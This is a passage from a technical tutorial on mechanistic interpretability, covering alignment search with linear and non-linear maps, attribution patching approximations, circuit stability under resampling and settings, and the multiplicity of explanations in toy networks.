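Model 2 now has an IIA of 100%. Model 1 predicts 0 for the swap in step 3, and it would also get 100% if we filled in the table with its predictions. The map computes the answers itself, and the network only has to supply a state that produces each answer.

### Experiments on trained and random networks

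The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose depth and width they could vary. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave the same pattern as before, with the IIA falling in the deeper layers. The non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, so the results no longer seemed to show that the equalities are in the first layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

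For an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even the non-linear one. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

The other task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the network should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using its one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening on the middle layer.

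| Network | Learned the task? | IIA with an 8-layer non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | 100% |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Below the random networks |
| Trained, 410 million parameters | Yes | Close to 100% |

The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

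Random networks violate the assumption that the network gets the right answers, so the proof doesn't cover them. They can still pass because random weights preserve enough information to distinguish the inputs, and a flexible map can turn that information into activations that produce the right name. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual wrong answer, but randomly drawn pairs almost never include such cases. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a sign that the map is computing part of the task.

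The problem also showed when the training and test prompts used different names, because the map then failed on the test prompts. It had passed earlier tests on new prompts only because they used names from the training prompts.

### Limiting what the map can do

A rotation may miss a variable that the network encodes in a complicated way, but a more flexible map can find variables that the network doesn't use.

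One reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out lookup tables like the one above. But linear maps may miss information that some networks seem to encode non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found such representations in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. DAS can handle the circle of weekdays found in some language models, because after a rotation it can swap the whole plane containing the circle. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the variable is linearly encoded, but admit that they can't justify their own intuition in favour of linearity. Linear maps can also mislead, as the wide random networks and the two words in BERT showed.

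Another reply is to report the IIA for maps of increasing complexity. A single curve tells us little, since researchers never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity for probes either. Comparing the curves for trained and random networks is more informative. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA even with random weights, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Training evidently made the variable easier to find, although the eight-layer score would be meaningless on its own.

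The third reply is to restrict which operations on the network count as evidence. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. If any map from physical states to computational states is allowed, an object can qualify trivially. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this problem to neural networks and shows that a system's variables depend on which operations we admit.

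Their example is a four-input circuit that computes a version of hierarchical equality. In one description, B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ records whether the last two are equal, and the output C records whether B₁ = B₂. In the other description, D₁ is the same as B₁, D₂ is the final answer, and C copies D₂. Each description converts exactly into the other, because B₂ is true if and only if D₁ = D₂.

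The two descriptions differ in what happens under intervention. Suppose all four inputs are 0, so that every variable is 1. Setting B₁ to 0 without changing B₂ changes C to 0, but setting D₁ to 0 without changing D₂ leaves C at 1. In the first description, this second operation changes both B₁ and B₂. Someone who treats it as a basic operation will get the second set of variables, so the choice of basic operations needs its own justification.

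For neural networks, one strict rule would allow only swaps that copy activations from the base or source. This rejects the lookup table for Model 2, which set h to 1 even though h was 0 on both inputs. But it also rejects good alignments. In the rotated AND network, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first input correctly produces the hidden state for (1, 1), in which neither unit has the value it had on the base or the source.

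A looser rule would allow only states that occur on some input. That rule works for the rotated network, but it forbids the swap that originally distinguished Models 1 and 2, because no input produces the resulting state. Since neither rule works in every case, analysts can instead state which operations they allow and check whether the conclusion changes under a stricter rule.

### The dispute over subspace patching

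Researchers already disagreed about linear maps before the non-linear result. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a subspace changes the output through a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the analyst wanted to find.

The earlier network with activations (x, 0, x), whose output is the sum of the last two, shows how this can mislead DAS. The correct direction is (0, 0, 1), because only the third activation carries x to the output in ordinary runs. But patching along the unit direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) from x = 1 into x = 0 also gives the predicted output of 1, with activations (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Patching from x = 0 into x = 1 correctly gives 0.

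Both directions therefore have perfect scores, even though two-thirds of the second direction's effect comes through an activation that is always 0 in ordinary runs. Holding that activation at 0 during the patch lowers the output from 1 to 1/3 for the second direction but leaves it at 1 for the correct one.

Training can even favour the wrong direction. If a larger output lowers the loss, as it often does with cross-entropy, the direction with the lowest loss is (1, 1, 2)/√6, which raises the output to 1.5.

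According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues made the same point about definitions in 2025. Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the DAS paper, co-wrote both the original criticism and Wu and colleagues' reply.

If "x is encoded along this direction" means only that patching the direction has the predicted effect, then (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) does qualify. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But an explanation of how the network normally computes its answer should identify the third activation, so for that purpose the illusion is an error. The non-linear result showed that the problem is broader, because a flexible map can pass the test even when the network has no working mechanism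 for the task.

### Testing an algorithm for dates in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* is a good example of how to support an alignment with further evidence. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers prompts such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months as a circle, so Llama might move six steps around it from August. It might instead add 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then convert 14 to February.

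One study used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three variables in Llama's activations at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. It did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition, training each separately. In the three date and time tasks, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two inputs was above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the result reached 100%. Llama therefore seems to combine the inputs in that MLP.

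These scores can't distinguish the two algorithms, since both combine a month and a number into another month. A subspace for the result might contain "February" or "14", and swapping it between month prompts would usually have the same effect either way.

To test whether the subspace holds the sum itself, the researchers patched activations from one task into another. They ran Llama on "6+8=", took the activations in the combined result subspaces for addition and months, and inserted them into a prompt about months. If the subspace holds 14, Llama should answer "February". Llama gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time in each of the three date and time tasks.

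They also patched activations from month questions into addition questions. Llama then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers. When Llama had answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the right sum in 63% of cases. This suggests many of the errors come from converting the sum to a month.

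This is much stronger evidence than another high IIA within one task. The researchers trained each subspace only on swaps within its own task, so training could not have taught the map that 14 means February. The patches support addition as the algorithm but don't show how Llama converts the sum. The study covers only one model.

Another check pointed to the same mechanism. Twenty-eight MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, write strongly to the addition subspace. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

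### Setting the map, the subspace and the test data

A rotation is a sensible first choice, and a non-linear map is worth trying only if there is a specific reason to expect a non-linear encoding. Either way, the analyst should train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map scores about as well on the random copy, it is too flexible for the result to mean anything. Comparing the IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy can also reveal a map that is computing the task's answers itself.

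To choose the subspace's dimension k, the analyst can start at 1 and increase it until the IIA on unseen inputs stops improving. The number of values the variable can take gives a rough upper limit on k. If a network represents each of n values as a fixed point, the differences between those points span at most n − 1 dimensions. A true-or-false variable then needs one dimension, and the day of the week needs at most six.

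Real networks may need more dimensions, because they can encode the same value differently in different contexts. The equality variables in the small network had an IIA of 0.88 with one dimension each, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. But a subspace with far more dimensions than the limit, like the 256 for a true-or-false relation in BERT, may hold something other than the variable. The analyst should then search inside it for the variable's inputs, as Geiger and colleagues did when they found the two words.

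The analyst should test the map on content that wasn't used to train it. Randomly splitting the base–source pairs isn't enough, because the same inputs will appear on both sides of the split. With 40 names, the analyst could use 24 for training, eight for choosing the layer and k, and the last eight only for the final score. If two tasks should share a variable, patching between them is an even better test, provided the analyst writes down the expected answers first.

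## Estimating effects and finding the stable structure

After choosing which parts of the network to study, the analyst measures how strongly each part affects the output. For a single input, the analyst can measure this effect exactly by running the network with the part changed. Uncertainty arises when the analyst averages the effects over a sample of inputs and uses the averages to decide which parts belong in the explanation.

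### From single effects to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a chain of estimates. It starts with the indirect effect of a part e on one input x, which is the change in an output score Y when e takes the value it has on a contrasting input x′:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

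(This is the indirect effect defined earlier, with the sign reversed.) The quantity the analyst wants is the average over every pair of inputs that represents the behaviour:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Nobody can run every pair, so the analyst estimates μ(e) by the mean over a sample of pairs. A selection rule then picks the circuit from the estimated means, for example by keeping every part whose mean is above a cut-off, or the n parts with the largest means.

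Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. Suppose we measure the connection from h to y in the three-input network, and the contrast for each of the eight inputs is the same input with the value of a flipped. Patching h lowers y from 1 to 0 on (1, 1, 1), an effect of −1, and raises it from 0 to 1 on (0, 1, 1), an effect of +1. It changes nothing on the other six inputs. The mean effect is therefore 0, and a rule that selects connections by their mean effect would drop this one, even though a and b affect the output only through it.

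A better score would be how close y is to its normal value, which is y when the normal output is 1 and 1 − y when it is 0. Both effects are then −1 and the mean is −0.25. Studies of language models usually do something similar by scoring each prompt's right answer against the answer to the contrasting prompt.

These parts are often edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) rank edges by the absolute size of their effects, because an edge that works against the right answer is still part of the mechanism. They also found that keeping only the top n edges often leaves components with no incoming or no outgoing edges. They therefore start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-ranked edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

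### Exact patching and its approximations

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output, so exact patching on 1,000 pairs of inputs would take over 32 million runs. In general, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the number of runs grows with the number of inputs times the number of parts for exact patching, but only with the number of inputs for attribution patching.

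Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, it estimates the effect as

EAP(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂Y/∂(input to v)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the normal input and z′ᵤ is its output on the contrasting one. The gradient on the right is the slope of the score at the normal input, so EAP treats the score as changing linearly with u's output. Scoring every edge takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass that computes all the gradients. For 1,000 pairs, that is about 3,000 passes.

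EAP's straight-line estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the two inputs. If the slope is zero at the normal input, EAP gives the edge a score of zero however large its real effect is. EAP therefore can't use KL divergence from the normal output as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum on the normal run, so its gradient there is zero.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over m points between the two inputs:

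EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂Y/∂(input to v), taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

A language model can't take a blend of two sentences as input, so the method blends the vectors that represent their tokens. The researchers used m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, and found that the circuits differed little for any m above 2.

The three-input network shows the effect of the extra points. Suppose the normal input is (0, 1, 1), the contrast is (1, 1, 1) and the edge runs from h to y. Along the line between the inputs, y equals a, so its slope is 1 everywhere except at a = 0, where y is at its cutoff and standard software reports a slope of 0.

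| Method | Values of a at which it takes the slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | None | 1 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two ends | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 | 0.8 |

In the other direction, from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), EAP gives the exact answer, −1. Its estimate for the same edge can therefore be exact or useless, depending on which input is treated as normal.

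The approximations are rough on real networks. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The exact effects explained only 27% of the variance in the estimates, and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. EAP still did well on the paper's main test, recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

That test is weak, however. Hanna and colleagues looked at how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it didn't reproduce the behaviour at all, presumably because it lacked a few edges that the rest of the circuit depends on. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were completely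 unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

EAP-IG avoided that failure, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks in the study. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, but its errors weren't consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was significantly further from the exact ranking than EAP's was. It did better than EAP among the 50 or so most important edges. On indirect object identification, when the metric was the difference between the two names' logits, both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching passed 0.8.

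An analyst can combine the methods to get most of the benefit of both. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges, then searching the rest with exact patching, which is slower.

### How much circuits change when the data change

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the sample of inputs and on the analyst's settings. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "greater than", in which the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first.

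They first measured effects on single inputs. In GPT-2 small, the only model for which they had enough compute to run exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary a lot.

These figures describe the spread between inputs, and the error in the average is much smaller. Over 100 independent inputs, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. An edge with a large effect will therefore stay in the circuit whatever the sample. Edges near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit depending on the sample, and a network with tens of thousands of edges has many of them.

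To see how much the circuits themselves change, the researchers used the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some inputs appeared several times and others not at all. Then they repeated the whole search. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits in pairs, using the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) ÷ (edges in at least one of them)

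The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 edges have an index of 15/25 = 0.6.

They also ran the search on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the last two columns exclude that task to give the fairest comparison. Each column averages the five remaining combinations of model and task in the paper's detailed results. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

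| What changed | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean overlap without subject–verb agreement | Mean circuit error without subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap result is considerably worse without the subject–verb agreement task. GPT-2 small had a perfect overlap of 1.00 on that task, but its circuit under the default settings had only one edge, so very little could change.

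Méloux and colleagues conclude that the particular edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is somewhat more stable. This may be right, but it is surprising that the circuits changed less with new data than with resampled data. If the datasets are the same size, an average over a new sample should vary about as much as an average over a bootstrap resample. The Llama circuits for indirect object identification also disagreed with the full model on 66–69% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment, compared with 15–22% with new datasets. Resampling alone doesn't easily explain this gap, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as dataset size.

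### How much they change when the settings change

The analyst's choices matter at least as much as the sample. For the instruction-trained Llama model, the researchers kept the data fixed and compared the circuits found under seven settings, which differed in the approximation, how they combined scores across inputs, and the replacement values. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, a typical member of the set.

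On indirect object identification, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, with a nine-edge circuit and the six-edge median circuit sharing one edge. But each circuit's output differed from the full model's on 69% of inputs, so this is mostly a difference between two bad explanations. A result on the "greater than" task is more worrying. A ten-edge circuit and the 28-edge median circuit each matched the full model on about 80% of inputs but shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

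A low Jaccard index can also result simply from a difference in circuit size. In the other Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 448 edges, which had a Jaccard index of 0.016 with the seven-edge median circuit. The index can be that high only if the larger circuit contained all seven edges. The two circuits are therefore compatible, although the larger one is far too inclusive. For this reason, the circuit sizes and the number of shared edges are worth reporting along with the index.

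The contrasting input is another setting. In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced it with the normal input plus random noise in the token vectors, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Two analysts who picked different amplitudes near that value could get noticeably different circuits. Strictly speaking, they would be answering different questions, one about which parts respond to a small disturbance and the other about which parts respond to a large one.

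Discovered circuits still vary less than random ones, which suggests they aren't arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies how circuits depend on defensible choices of method, reports an instability of 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. In a larger comparison by Méloux and colleagues, 330 circuits for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. Four edges appeared in over 80% of the circuits, and the most common one, from MLP layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Some edges are therefore important under almost any settings, but they are a small part of any one circuit.

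Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of 20 edges would have to share at least 18 to pass. Méloux and colleagues stress that the figure is tentative, and only the one-edge circuit passes in their bootstrap results. Researchers could also easily game a fixed threshold by reporting only a few obvious edges, because such a circuit is more likely to pass than a fuller one.

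The study is also limited to EAP and its relatives, on three simple tasks, in models with at most about a billion parameters. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly because its minor edges vary. We would expect unstable circuits if several explanations fit equally well, a problem that more data does not fix, but sampling noise and approximation errors also produce them.

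### Two edges near the cut-off

Averages that look precise can give unstable circuits. For example, suppose edge A has a true mean effect of 0.10 and edge B has one of 0.09. Each effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across inputs, and the analyst has 100 independent inputs.

1. Each estimated mean has a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.01.
2. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two means has a standard error of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014.
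3. The true difference is 0.01, or about 0.71 standard errors.
4. If the errors are also normally distributed, the estimated difference has the wrong sign in about 24% of samples.

So if the circuit has room for only one of these edges, it will contain the wrong one about a quarter of the time. A fixed cut-off at 0.095 does worse. It keeps A alone in only 48% of samples, both edges in 21%, neither in 21%, and B alone in 10%.

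We would need about 540 inputs to reduce the share of samples with the wrong order to 5%. Fewer are enough if the two effects tend to be large on the same inputs, because part of the error then cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the effects, 100 inputs give the wrong order 16% of the time instead of 24%.

Because the two edges are almost equally important, the mistake often hardly matters for predicting the network's output. It matters more when people read the circuit as a claim that some parts belong to the mechanism and others don't, because there is very little evidence here for including A and excluding B. The accurate conclusion is that both edges have an effect of roughly 0.1 and can't be ranked from the data.

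### Keeping the edges that survive many settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with the analyst's choice of pruning settings. The method applies to the attribution graph for a single prompt and works like this:

1. Compute the full attribution graph once.
2. Prune it under B different settings. Each setting has one threshold for nodes and one for edges, and each threshold gives the share of the total influence to keep.
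3. Give every edge the score s(e) = (number of settings under which it survives) ÷ B.
4. Call an edge core if s(e) = 1, contingent if s(e) is at least 0.5 but below 1, and noise if it is below 0.5.

The core edges form the consensus circuit. Finding it takes little extra time because the most computationally intensive step runs only once. Parekh measured an increase of 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%.

The settings must not be nested. If each one keeps everything the stricter ones keep, the consensus is just the strictest circuit, and the other settings add nothing. This would happen if three settings kept 60%, 80% and 90% of the influence through nodes and, respectively, 95%, 98% and 99% of the influence through edges. Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds. One setting has a strict node threshold and a lenient edge threshold (60% and 99%), while another has the reverse (90% and 95%).

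Across nine crossed settings, the pruned graphs had a mean pairwise overlap of only 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and reportedly kept 81% of the influence on Gemma and 89% on Llama.

Those percentages need some caution. Parekh defines influence retained as a circuit's share of the total edge weight. But in a separate analysis with three settings, the core edges have 78% of the influence and the contingent edges have 45%. No edge is in both groups and the two figures add up to 123%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

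A patching experiment is better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus circuit's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. So the consensus nodes matter more than most. But in the analysis with three settings, an edge's stability score had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating it, so the score is a poor guide to how much an individual edge matters.

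The score s(e) is the fraction of settings on the analyst's list in which the edge survives, so s(e) = 0.9 does not mean a 90% probability that the edge is part of the network's mechanism. Parekh compares the score to the inclusion probabilities of Bayesian statistics, but says that it is not a posterior probability. If an edge survives six settings out of nine, its score is 0.67. If the analyst then adds nine lenient settings that all keep the edge, the score rises to 15/18, or 0.83, although nobody has learned anything new about the network.

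The pruned graphs also share any flaws in the original graph. If the learned features misrepresent the computation, a false edge can remain at every pruning setting and get a score of 1. CIRCUS tests only whether an edge depends on the pruning thresholds for a given prompt, so the edge may not hold for other prompts, other learned features or other ways of building the graph.

### Abstaining on borderline parts

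Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the sample of inputs, and offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method can wrap around any circuit search whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently, with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and record how often each part ends up in the circuit.
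4. Certify a part as in the circuit if its frequency is above a threshold τ, and as out of it if its frequency is below 1 − τ. Abstain on the others and leave them out of the circuit.

Because the frequencies are estimates, the decision in step 4 uses a statistical test that allows for the limited number of runs and the large number of parts. Overall, the chance that any certification is wrong is at most 0.1%.

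In the two-edge example, suppose the estimated means equal the true ones, the circuit has room for one edge, and p = 0.6, so that about 40 of the 100 inputs remain in each run. The circuit then includes edge A in about 72% of runs and edge B in 28%. With τ = 0.95, neither percentage is high enough to certify that edge as in the circuit or low enough to certify it as out, so the method abstains on both.

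The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. A part that passes keeps its status if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. With r edits, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pʳ, so the part's frequency can't change by more than that. If the frequency starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95, r is 1 when p = 0.6 and 59 when p = 0.99.

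According to the theorem, the certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof establishes only the slightly weaker result that the frequency with which runs include the part stays on the same side of one half. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, a frequency of 0.96 could fall to 0.56 after one edit. Most runs would still include the part, but someone who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset would have to abstain.

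Large values of r can also leave the search with no data. The language tasks used 100 prompts each, so a deletion rate of 0.99 leaves an average of one prompt per run and would leave none in about 37% of runs. An edge can't reach a frequency of 0.85, the lowest threshold in the paper, unless the search also returns it in many of these empty runs. Unless the software handles empty datasets specially, a certificate for 42 or more edits therefore depends partly on what the search returns by default. The paper's setting for indirect object identification, a deletion rate of 0.95 with r = 9, doesn't have this problem because a run almost always has some prompts left.

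In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying search, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones on new prompts of the same kind, and smaller:

| Task | Edges in the ordinary circuit | Edges in the certified circuit | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 30% | 12.9% | 100% |
| Harder version of the same task | 20% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Greater than | 4% | 1% | 100% |

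For the first task, 12.9% is still about 4,200 edges, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit for the harder version was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and threshold separately for each task and reported the best results, which favours their method somewhat.

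The paper's largest gains are in image recognition, but they are hard to interpret. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right only 7% of the time. A circuit that explains the network should also reproduce its mistakes. The researchers built a separate circuit for each class of object and tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The high accuracy may partly be due to circuits that can no longer give any answer except their own class.

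The certificate doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A search that ignores the data and always returns the same edges would pass with a frequency of 1 and tolerate any number of edits. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the ablation value, score or approximation, which reduced the overlap to below 0.1 in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. CIRCUS and Certified Circuits therefore don't replace each other. An analyst could vary the settings and the data together and record how often each edge survives, but the formula for r would then hold only within each setting.

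Resampling needn't take much computing. With EAP or EAP-IG, the analyst can save each edge's score on each input, and then only has to average the scores and select edges again for each resample. Anani and colleagues did this on an image network and completed 1,000 runs in 2.4 seconds. Repeating the full search each time would have taken about 17 minutes.

### What to report

For the two edges in the example, a useful report would look like this:

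| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean effect | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Share of bootstrap resamples in which it ranks first | 76% | 24% |
| Certified status (p = 0.6, τ = 0.95) | Abstain | Abstain |

The interval for the difference between the effects of edges A and B runs from about −0.02 to 0.04. Both edges clearly have an effect, but it is uncertain which effect is larger. A diagram that showed A but not B would hide this.

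An interval of this kind covers only sampling error. If the effects come from EAP, the interval may be narrow but in the wrong place, because the approximation can be off by a factor of two no matter how many inputs are used. The analyst should therefore measure the final candidates by exact patching. For 100 edges and 100 pairs of inputs, this takes 10,000 runs, which is feasible even when testing every edge is not.

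The inputs for these final measurements should be ones that played no part in the selection. An edge that made it into the circuit because it had a high average in one sample probably had some luck, and its average will tend to be lower in the next. The number of candidates matters as well. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any effect, 95% intervals would still exclude zero for about 1,600 of them. Asiaee points out that the usual estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, and proposes intervals that stay valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. (The same care applies to an interval for IIA.)

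When analysts report how often an edge was included, they should state what varied between the circuits. "This edge appeared in 90% of circuits" could refer to bootstrap resamples, pruning thresholds or random seeds, and each supports a different claim. Analysts should also give a separate list of the edges on which a method abstained, because leaving them out of the circuit makes it look as if they were shown to be irrelevant.

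*Explanation Multiplicity* lists the settings to record: the objective of the search, the ablation method, the source of contrasting inputs, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed, and whether the parts are heads, neurons or something else. The report should also include the settings the analyst tried and rejected. Otherwise, a reader who sees an edge under one ablation method can't know that it disappeared under three others.

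## Separating models that fit equally well

A larger sample gives more precise estimates, but it can't distinguish explanations that make the same predictions on every input. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network, so it is hard to know how common this problem is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies networks small enough to search exhaustively.

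### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The network in their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output.

The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. On average, 535.8 complete sets of labels worked for each circuit.

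They also searched in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, not counting any that a larger one already included, and both formulas had at least one. Altogether, this tiny network had 45,702 perfect explanations.

The paper's explanations of another network of the same size show where such large numbers come from. In one circuit, a neuron in the first hidden layer counts as NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) with a cut-off of −0.003, but as NOR (true only if both inputs are 0) with a cut-off of 0.321. Either label works if the later neurons get suitable labels.

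Other explanations make different predictions only for combinations of neuron values that no input produces. In the same circuit, suppose one neuron, p, represents "the inputs are equal" and another, q, represents "the inputs aren't both 1". One explanation says the output is NOT p, and another says it is q AND NOT p. They disagree only when p and q are both false, which no input can cause because the two inputs would have to be different and also both 1. But an experimenter could set both neurons to the values that represent "false" and see which prediction is right.

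Some of the explanations aren't rivals at all. Out of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network, and they form two pairs. For example, one pair consists of

NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each neuron counts as true. The other pair computes XOR and then combines it with A OR B, which doesn't change the result. Counting each pair as one algorithm reduces the network's 12 perfect mappings to six. The totals are therefore higher than the number of different algorithms that fit, although the six mappings still put variables in different neurons.

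When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. This is probably because a network that has to compute more gates with the same neurons has fewer to spare.

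The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images from the standard MNIST dataset. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, and the earlier layers taken whole are one, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. But the part they searched was about as small as the toy networks, so we learn little from the result about the larger layers.

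### What toy networks can show

A perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation, and this study provides thousands of counterexamples. Poor training alone doesn't explain this. Lowering the final training error made little difference, and training on noisy inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

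We can't predict from these counts how many explanations a language model will have. A language model has vastly more possible circuits, but it also performs many more tasks, and in the toy networks these two changes had opposite effects on the number of explanations. A circuit for a language task might also have to match the full model on thousands of prompts, while an XOR circuit has to get only four input combinations right. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

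### Whether there has to be one explanation

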